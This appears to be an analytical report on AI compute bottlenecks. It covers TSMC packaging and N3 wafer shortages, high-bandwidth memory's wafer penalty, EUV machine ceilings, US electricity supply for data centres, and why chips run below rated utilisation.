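Packaging capacity ran short first. In December 2023, TSMC could process only 14,000–15,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the worst of the shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC responded by expanding capacity. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites figures from the research firm TrendForce that put it at 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, eight to ten times the December 2023 level. On the same figures, the gap between supply and demand narrows from about 20% to about 10% over 2026.

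SemiAnalysis lists data centres and their power among the main constraints of the following period, and Patel's interviewer recalled power as the bottleneck of 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks only chip components, finds that HBM became the tightest constraint among them in 2025. These accounts can all be correct, because different buyers faced different shortages.

Processor wafers were the easiest input to get, because AI companies could take them from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic (processor) wafers. Phone and PC makers used much of the rest, and AI chip designers could outbid them for more wafers until those customers had few left to give up.

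### Full fabs at TSMC

N3 reached that point quickly because nearly every accelerator family moved to it at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, the processors that accompany them and networking chips.

TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory space that chipmaking machines need, so it must build more before it can install more machines. Meanwhile, it is running N3 lines beyond their nominal capacity and moving some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years and attribute the shortage to late investment. The AI boom began at the end of 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

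Some wafers meant for phones could still go to AI chips, particularly as rising memory prices make handsets more expensive. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, would make an extra 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, that is two gigawatts of chips, about a tenth of the 20 gigawatts he expects the United States to add this year. The extra GPUs would help, but they would also need memory.

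Shortages also make early orders more valuable. Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. When Google asked TSMC for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026, according to Patel, who says he inferred this account from supply-chain data. A developer's access to chips in a given year can therefore depend on its supplier's demand forecast from two years earlier.

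CNAS reached a similar conclusion to SemiAnalysis about a wafer shortage in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. But Epoch AI's component estimates draw partly on analysts' reports, so this agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The 86% figure in particular is a projection for a future year from one firm's model.

### Why HBM uses so much silicon

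High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up more chip area than standard memory in exchange for speed, a trade-off that Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, explained at a chip conference in August 2026. A DRAM die stores data in banks, blocks that it can read separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), a die of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, has 32 banks, while a die of HBM4, the newest generation, has 256. Running so many banks at once requires extra area for data paths, power delivery and the vertical wires that connect the stacked dies. One die of HBM3E, the previous generation, supplies 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for DDR5.

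High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times the wafer area of standard DRAM for the same number of bits. Sreeramaneni said the ratio was "definitely not getting better", and Chiam and colleagues expect it to approach four with HBM4. Each new accelerator also carries more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, roughly double the H200's 141. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

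These ratios explain how a fairly small product can disrupt the whole memory market. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. At three times the area per bit, it would need about 22% of the wafers. The same ratio makes it hard to get more HBM by diverting memory from consumers. If phone and PC makers cut their shipments by a quarter, they would free up bits equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand, but the wafers used to make those bits would yield only about a third as many bits of HBM, or about 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues think a drop of 10–15% is more likely, and that memory makers have already planned for it.

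Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM has traditionally earned them higher margins, but contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58–63% in the second, roughly tripling overall. According to Chiam and colleagues, margins on ordinary memory were close to or even above those on HBM by March. AI companies that want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it in their 2027 contracts.

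### Shortage now, glut later?

New memory fabs will not help much before 2028. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the three big suppliers control 95% of global memory supply and that Micron's two new plants in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest. Samsung and SK Hynix plan four more fabs in South Korea, at a cost of 800 trillion won. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV lithography machines.

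Investment in DRAM production is rising moderately. SEMI (2026), the chip-equipment industry's association, expects spending on DRAM equipment to grow 29% in 2026, to $37 billion. Counterpoint Research, which sells market forecasts, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, more than six months sooner than it previously forecast. If all the added capacity went to HBM, the number of wafers available for it would more than triple. The supply of HBM therefore depends on both how much capacity memory makers build and how much of their capacity they use for HBM.

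Memory booms have often ended in overproduction, and some observers expect this one to do the same. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis from September (Howell, 2026), describes AI's demand for HBM as a cause of shortages across industries and warns that overcapacity could follow. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors had begun to worry about overcapacity by July. But the head of SK Hynix has warned that demand will exceed supply in 2030 even with the new plants. As a memory maker, SK Hynix has an interest in customers believing that.

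Memory is in short supply partly because manufacturers worry about a glut. A fab ordered today will start selling memory in about three years, and a company that expects prices to have collapsed by then will build less. Memory makers are signing more long-term contracts, which shift some of this risk to buyers. Counterpoint Research also sees a risk of double ordering, in which server makers order more memory than they need because they expect to receive only part of it. The extra orders look like real demand to suppliers until they disappear. A glut would give AI developers cheap memory for a while, but manufacturers would then invest less in the next round of fabs.

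### Do EUV machines set the ceiling?

Patel expects the tightest step to move again by 2028 or 2029, from the fabs to ASML. His argument is a division:

**gigawatts of AI chips per year = EUV machines in service ÷ machines needed per gigawatt**

Patel estimates that a gigawatt's worth of Rubin chips requires 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from an older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At 20 EUV exposures each, the N3 wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five exposures per memory wafer. An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year. Dividing 2 million by that gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

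Chipmakers already have 250–300 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. If they receive 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a number rising to 100 a year by 2030, they will have about 700 by the end of that year. Producing one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 machines, so 700 could produce 200 gigawatts a year if every machine were used only for AI.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are Patel's estimates, not ASML's guidance. He puts ASML's output at 70 machines a year at one point in the interview and 60 at another, though the difference hardly affects the result. If deliveries stayed at 70 a year until 2030, the ceiling would be about 180 gigawatts, and if they climbed to 200 a year, it would be about 260. Most of the machines in service in 2030 will be ones that chipmakers already own or that ASML will deliver at roughly its present pace.

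The machines' speed matters more. Patel leaves out improvements to them "for simplicity's sake", although he says that their capabilities have more than doubled since the early models and that ASML is raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the machines delivered from 2026 onwards worked twice as fast as he assumes, the ceiling would be about 325 gigawatts. AI's share of the machines' time matters about as much in the other direction, because AI would get only 120 gigawatts if it had 60% of that time, which is its current share of N3.

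To see when the ceiling might start to bind, it helps to set it beside the growth in AI chips, beginning with the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026. Leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, so if computing capacity continues to grow 2.5-fold a year, its power needs should grow about 1.8-fold. Starting from the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 in 2025, and filling in ASML's deliveries for 2028 and 2029 by a straight line, gives the following rough comparison:

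| Year | EUV machines at year end | Ceiling if AI gets them all | New AI chips on current trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 100 GW | 20 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 120 GW | 35 GW |
| 2028 | 510 | 145 GW | 60 GW |
| 2029 | 605 | 175 GW | 110 GW |
| 2030 | 705 | 200 GW | 200 GW |

In 2026 AI needs about 70 machines' worth of exposures, which leaves 275 machines for other customers. If those customers kept all 275, AI would run short in 2029. That date fits Patel's timing, but the calculation relies on most of his assumptions.

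Money and fab space would probably limit production before EUV machines did. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion a year, or nearly a tenth of world output by the measure You used for AI spending. The EUV machines also need fabs to house them. At 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would require 11 million wafers a year, while the smartphone figures above imply that TSMC will make little more than a million in 2026, or perhaps somewhat more if other products take a large part of the remaining 40%. Either way, TSMC or its rivals would have to expand their cleanroom space several-fold in four years. The EUV ceiling is best read as an upper bound that growth might reach if funding and fab construction both kept up.

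AI companies could afford to pay ASML far more, since the 3.5 machines behind a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, a small part of the $50 billion. But Patel thinks higher prices would raise production only slowly. The light source comes from San Diego, another major part from Connecticut and the optics from the German firm Zeiss, where he guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people do the work. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors. He also thinks the suppliers don't believe the demand forecasts, and each one plans for a little less than its customer asks for. Their doubts could ease faster than mirror production can grow, since a few years of full order books tend to convince suppliers that demand is real.

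His interviewer suggested using older fabs instead, since they have plenty of capacity and chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, as China does. Patel concedes that this may happen if computing becomes valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform much worse than their raw speed suggests. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips, so smaller dies lose time on communication. His example is a roughly 20-fold gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations when running certain models at a fixed speed. But he also says that both generations use essentially the same process. The example therefore shows how much chipmakers can gain from better networking and design without a newer process, and some of those gains should carry over to older fabs.

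### A 2024 forecast, two years on

In 2024 Epoch AI's median estimate was that a single developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents available for a training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million. The estimate assumes that one developer would hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training. At a 25% share, the median requires about 500 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

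So far the world is ahead of that path. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then by 60% a year, total sales will rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 540 million by the end of 2030. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 500 million in 2029. Packaging capacity has also grown faster than TSMC planned at the time. Its plan to expand by 60% a year through 2026 would have brought capacity to about 87,000 wafers a month, well below TrendForce's latest figure.

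The forecast was less accurate about what would be scarce. Epoch AI correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would be the main short-term limits on chip production, but it thought wafers were unlikely to become the main limit. It assumed that data-centre GPUs would take around 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030. The share across all leading-edge processes was still only about 11% in 2025, so the assumption has not failed yet, but AI's share of N3 in 2026 is far higher. Epoch AI did mention that Nvidia might one day outbid Apple, which took around 90% of N3 output in 2023, but it left this possibility out of its main projection.

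Epoch AI also expected electricity to run short before chips, but SemiAnalysis and CNAS now say chip production limits how fast developers can expand, at least for 2026. A chip shortage gives power companies and data-centre builders some time to catch up, but whether they do depends on how quickly they can connect new sites.

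## Will electricity limit frontier training?

Electricity does not limit the largest training runs at the end of 2026. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, can supply about three times the power that training GPT-6 Astra probably needed. From 2028, however, AI chips in the United States would, on current trends, need more power than even optimists have shown how to provide.

### From chips to gigawatts

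A site's power needs follow from three quantities:

**site power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead**

Epoch AI has estimated how much power data centres built on Nvidia's GB200 systems need in addition to what the GPUs draw, which is up to about 1,200 watts each. The general-purpose processors, storage and connections in the same server multiply that figure by 1.53. Network switches and management machines elsewhere in the building multiply it by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by another 1.4. Together these factors multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs use about 40% of the site's power. A site needs roughly 2,900 watts for each GPU, or 290 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 of them. The factors come largely from Nvidia's specifications and describe a site at full load. Real sites vary, especially in cooling.

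Analysts often give a site's "IT power", which covers the computing equipment but leaves out the final factor of 1.4. A site with 1,000 MW (one gigawatt) of IT power therefore needs about 1,400 MW at its peak. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes.

The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI trained it with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days on GB200s at 40% utilisation, it needed about 120,000 of them and 350 MW of power. OpenAI has not disclosed the chips or the training duration, and the compute figure is a rough estimate.

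### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, but the power behind the largest runs has grown only about 2.2 times. Chips do more arithmetic with each unit of energy than they used to, and developers spread the work over more days:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)**

Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by 26–50% a year, which slows growth in power demand, as does the 40% annual gain in chips' energy efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and run length grows by 50%, power grows by a factor of 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5), or about 2.4 a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold instead, the factor is about 2.1.

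Efficiency has the same effect at single data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Record capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and record power 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency has improved by about 40% a year.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at the old rate. Many already last more than 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks finishing with an outdated design. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10–20% a year until 2030. If each year run length grows by 10% and compute grows 4.5-fold, power has to grow 2.9-fold. Developers could also accept slower growth in compute, which would slow the growth in power demand.

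### The 2030 forecast and the sites of 2026

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, and Epoch AI, uses these trends to forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW. Power would grow from around 100 MW, multiplying by 2.2 to 2.9 each year, or by roughly 50 to 200 over five years. The forecast extrapolates demand and does not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

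One year of growth at those rates would bring the largest run to 220–290 MW in 2026. The estimate of 350 MW for GPT-6 Astra is a little higher, though its margin of error is much wider than the difference. So far, there is no sign that runs have fallen behind the forecast.

The largest AI data centers have much more power capacity than training runs use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November with 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

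Epoch AI's ten-month doubling time, published in September 2026, may be slightly too short. Growth from the record of 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in November 2026 implies a doubling time of nearly 13 months. At either pace, the largest site's power, including cooling, would pass 4 GW in 2028 and reach 16 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Announced projects support 4 GW better than 16 GW. OpenAI's Stargate programme, for example, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but across seven American sites. A 16 GW run would probably have to use several sites at once.

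A training run of 10^28 FLOP, the total the MIT Technology Review Insights briefing associated with AGI, would need about 3.7 GW on GB200s, again over 90 days at 40% utilisation. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips from 2030 could do the same run with 0.7 GW, half of what New Carlisle already has.

The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold, and by 2.5 for overhead. Actual use is lower, because some chips are not yet installed and few run at their rated maximum all the time.

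### The case that the grid will hold AI back

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. According to the newsletter writer ruima (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that it was more accurate to describe the company as short of power than short of GPUs.

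The problem is mostly getting connected to the grid. The United States has plenty of spare generating capacity for most of the year. S&P Global found that coal plants and the main type of gas plant ran at only 50–55% of capacity on average over the past decade. But supply must match demand at every moment, including the hottest afternoons, and the power has to reach the site. Before a power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator studies how it would change flows across the network and what upgrades it would require. The median wait for a power plant to connect has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress.

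Power equipment is also slow to arrive. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that the wait for a transformer has grown from 24–30 months to four or five years. The major makers of gas turbines have orders to fill until at least 2029, according to Energy Central, an industry site. SemiAnalysis says in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) that it had predicted American AI would need over 28 GW by 2026, up from about 3 GW in 2023.

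Local opposition is harder to measure, but it is growing. Residents worry about pollution and about paying for the power lines and plants that data centres need. The evidence on bills is mixed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a study by the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Columbia Business School lists household bills, local moratoriums and grid queues among the reasons developers now look for power before they choose a site.

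### The case that developers can buy their way out

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argued that power shortages would delay data centres by months, not years. American electricity supply has been flat for decades, but so have inflation-adjusted prices, which suggests that demand was flat too and builders had little reason to add capacity. AI is increasing demand, and its developers can afford higher prices. In leading data centres the chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so tripling the price of power would raise their combined cost by only 18%.

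Waiting for power costs developers far more than paying extra for it. At $38 billion per gigawatt and a useful life of five years, each month that a finished data centre sits idle wastes more than $600 million per gigawatt. Developers therefore have good reason to choose power that is available sooner, even if it is more expensive.

Gas turbines are the main way to avoid the grid queue. Small turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than a standard gas plant, but they arrive in 18–24 months instead of 36–48. xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis opened in 2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW and about a dozen gas turbines, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. xAI had rented turbines and run them before it received permits. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Avoiding the grid queue this way can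 worsen local opposition.

Epoch AI estimates that GE Vernova and Siemens alone will make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030, and the two companies' stated plans add up to nearly 250 GW between 2026 and 2030. Much of that will go outside the United States, which provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine deliveries follow the same pattern, about 70 GW would reach American customers, and grid planners would count on only 80% of that, or about 57 GW, at peak times. AI developers would have to share this capacity with everyone else who wants a gas plant, or outbid them. Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller makers would add to the total.

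Solar projects take 18–24 months to build, compared with 3–15 years for most alternatives, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Is The Cheapest Way To Meet Rising Demand* reports that Texas has added 28 GW of solar and 15 GW of large batteries since 2020, but only 4 GW of gas. Data centres also need power at night, so Epoch AI counts 200 GW of new panels as only 40 GW of data-centre supply. Developers could do without the grid by combining panels, batteries and some backup gas on one site, but as of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar.

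Flexible demand is the largest item on Epoch AI's list and the least certain. Utilities build the grid for its busiest hours, so a data centre that cuts its use in those hours can use capacity that sits idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University, whose study CFR describes, calculated that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, so a site would lose around a quarter of its power during those hours. Each cut would last less than two hours on average.

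A training run could probably tolerate these cuts in power use, since it already has to recover when chips fail. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. But nobody has tried them at close to 76 GW, and Epoch AI thinks the study may be too optimistic. A data centre that accepts the cuts still needs a transformer and a grid connection.

### Which projects got their power in 2026?

The biggest data center projects mostly avoided long waits for a grid connection. New Carlisle grew from 398 MW of IT power in June 2025 to 1,037 MW in November 2026. Colossus 2 had no working AI chips in early September 2025 and about 950 MW a year later. Abilene had about 300 MW running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and 824 MW by November. None of these sites could have grown so quickly if it had waited 55 months for a connection.

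Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has done worse. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have a million H100-equivalents by October. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) instead gives 536,000 for October and projects 1.16 million for the third quarter of 2028. Some of the shortfall reflects a revised estimate rather than a delay, because the June data already put the site at 760,000. It is unclear how much of the rest was due to limited power.

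Smaller projects seem to have struggled more. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and blames a lack of power equipment. The 12 GW probably leaves out much AI capacity, since Patel expects the United States to add 20 GW of it this year. Still, a list of the largest sites includes only projects that went well, so the broader rate of delays and cancellations is the better guide to the industry.

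Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centres, predicts in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) that half of all proposals above 100 MW will go ahead and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that operators will use 25% of the total planned power. On those assumptions, the share should be somewhat higher, because sites that fall short will still use some power.

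Developers keep proposing large data centers despite growing local opposition and new legislation. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026. North America's share of the planned power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), and developers of the largest projects still plan to build them with no grid connection.

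On this evidence, Epoch AI is right so far about the leading developers, but the pessimists are right about many others. Delays of a few months also matter less than they may seem. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and every project slips by six months, capacity at any given date will be about a third lower but will grow at the same rate.

### How long would the extra power last?

Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030, which Epoch considered aggressive. At current chip production, demand would reach that level sooner. The table below starts with the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 and adds the growth in chip supply projected in the previous section, along with 40% for cooling and losses. It assumes that 72% of the capacity ends up in the United States, as it has since 2022.

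| End of year | US AI power if chip additions grow 2.5-fold a year | If they grow 60% a year after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2026 | 40 GW | 40 GW |
| 2027 | 75 GW | 65 GW |
| 2028 | 140 GW | 90 GW |
| 2029 | 250 GW | 120 GW |
| 2030 | 450 GW | 155 GW |

The total passes 100 GW in 2028 on the faster path and in 2029 on the slower one. These are rated maximums, so actual consumption would be lower, but the faster path is still hard to believe. According to Berkeley Lab figures reported in ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom*, American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The whole country therefore used about 4,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 457 GW, and on the faster path AI alone would need nearly as much by 2030.

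Forecasts based on building projects are far lower. In *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), EPRI expects all data centres, including those that do no AI work, to use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now. At the 2023 level of national consumption, that is an average of about 40–80 GW. The low end assumes that most sites under construction open, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The range is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios, so it may rise again. Anthropic has forecast that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028, which is also well below both paths in the table.

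If chip production comes close to the faster path, power will therefore probably become a tighter limit than chips in the United States around 2028, and developers will have to put more of their chips in other countries. If fabs or financing hold chip production back, the power industry will have about one more year to add capacity.

The largest training runs would probably be among the last things a power shortage disrupted. In 2025, AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, so a developer short of power, like one short of chips, can protect an important run by serving fewer users or running fewer experiments.

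## Why do chips run below their rated speed, and how much can software recover?

Recent figures for utilisation at large AI developers range from about 11% to 46%. Chips fall short of their rated speed mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from another chip. Better software can shorten the wait, so developers could in principle get several times more training out of the chips they already own.

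### Memory against arithmetic

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between memory and processor. It determines which part of the chip limits the program, according to the roofline rule:

**attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems can perform 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers and read 8 × 10^12 bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, according to *LatentMoE* (2026), a paper on model design. With 16-bit numbers its peak is a quarter as high, at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 310 for each byte it can read. If a program performs fewer operations per byte than that, the arithmetic circuits are idle some of the time while data arrives from memory.

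Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, whose intensity is well above the threshold. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes 2 × 8,192^3, or about 1.1 × 10^12 operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 4 × 10^8 bytes, provided the chip moves each number only once. The intensity is about 2,700 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes 0.44 milliseconds and moving the data takes 0.05 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so faster memory would not speed up the multiplication.

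Generating text for a single user is the opposite case. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. For every token, the chip has to read every parameter and performs only two operations on each, or one operation per byte. This limits the chip to 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak, which produces about 57 tokens a second. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate text no faster.

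Serving many users together recovers much of this loss. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token, so the intensity rises roughly in proportion to the number of users. But the chip must also read each conversation's key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that other users can't share, so long conversations lower the intensity again. Developers therefore compress the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing most of it in 4-bit numbers, which takes nearly half the space of the 8-bit version.

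Nvidia now sells separate hardware for generating tokens. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, due in the third quarter of 2026, at about 150 terabytes a second, nearly 19 times that of a GB200 GPU. The memory sits on the processor die, which has room for only half a gigabyte. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, too little for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter.

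### Four ways to split a model

During training, chips must store the model's parameters, the gradients (the corrections to each parameter) and the running averages that smooth them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly 8 bytes of memory per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 560 gigabytes, about three times the memory of one B200 GPU, so it has to be spread over several chips that exchange results.

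GPUs can exchange data much faster within a rack than between racks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its first open-weight model on Nvidia's GB300 systems. In these systems, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack, but only 50 gigabytes a second to GPUs in other racks.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. At the end of every step, the groups average their gradients, which amount to about as much data as the model. Software can send the gradients of some layers while the chips still work on others, so this method tolerates slow links. If one group finishes late, the others sit idle because no group can start the next step without the average.

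Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips, which work on the same layer for the same tokens. The chips have to add up their partial results before the next operation can begin, so slow links cause long delays. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, each passing on a list of 8,192 numbers per token, and eight GB200 GPUs process 8,192 tokens together. The arithmetic for one layer takes about 0.7 milliseconds at full speed. Each GPU also sends about 235 megabytes every time the group adds up its results, according to the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and this normally happens twice per layer. Together, the two exchanges take 0.5 milliseconds within a rack and 9.4 milliseconds between racks.

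Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. Only the results at the boundaries between blocks have to travel, so it needs little bandwidth. But the last chips have nothing to do when a batch of data enters the pipeline, and the first have nothing to do as it drains. If the software cuts the batch into *M* pieces and there are *P* stages, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

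**idle share = (*P* − 1) ÷ (*P* + *M* − 1)**

With 8 stages and 8 pieces the idle share is 47%, and with 64 pieces it falls to 10%.

Expert parallelism suits a design called a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Different experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and the results have to travel back. Chips whose experts receive fewer tokens finish early and sit idle until the busier chips are done.

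Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) found that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time for DeepSeek-V3, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The experts' matrices are also small, so they make poor use of the arithmetic circuits. Matrix products take about 70% of the time for a version of Meta's Llama 3 without experts, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Developers accept low utilisation because a mixture of experts needs far fewer operations for the same quality, so it can still be cheaper to train.

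Much of the traffic can overlap with useful work. DeepSeek built a kernel, a program that runs directly on the chip, which computes with one group of experts while the tokens for the next group are still in transit. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than with well-tuned code that lacked this feature, and up to 1.96 times faster where delays mattered most. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the traffic can be hidden completely if the chip performs no more than 6,144 operations for each byte its link can carry. Within a rack, a GB200 GPU performs about 5,600 at 8-bit precision, just under that limit. But when the kernel keeps arithmetic, memory and network all busy at once, chips draw so much power that they have to slow down.

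Reflection kept the most demanding exchanges inside racks when it pretrained Beam. Its engineers found that one routine for rescaling numbers used so much of each GPU that the communication software could not run alongside it. Replacing that routine cut the time per training step by 10%.

### Measuring utilisation

The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), counts a model's arithmetic by the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

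**MFU = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)**

Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Training needed 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. At their 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, the GPUs could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, so utilisation was about 13%.

Reflection itself reports a utilisation of 21% while the run was going smoothly and 18% averaged over all the steps it executed. The second figure is lower because the chips took a while to get back to full speed after each restart. Most of the gap between 18% and 13% is time lost to failures and to other uses of the cluster, so the run's utilisation depends on what the average includes.

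The utilisation figure also depends on sequence length. In later stages of Beam's training, it fell to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with 512,000. Part of that decline occurs because the formula leaves out the comparisons between each token and earlier ones, which take up more of the arithmetic as sequences get longer.

The utilization figure depends even more on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion parameters active per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, largely with 8-bit arithmetic. Training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. The chips therefore averaged about 330 trillion useful operations a second, which is 16% of their 8-bit peak or 33% of their 16-bit peak. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Behemoth, as quoted by the forum commentator Nesov, gives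 390 trillion operations a second per GPU. If Meta used H100s, that is 20% of the 8-bit peak or 39% of the 16-bit peak.

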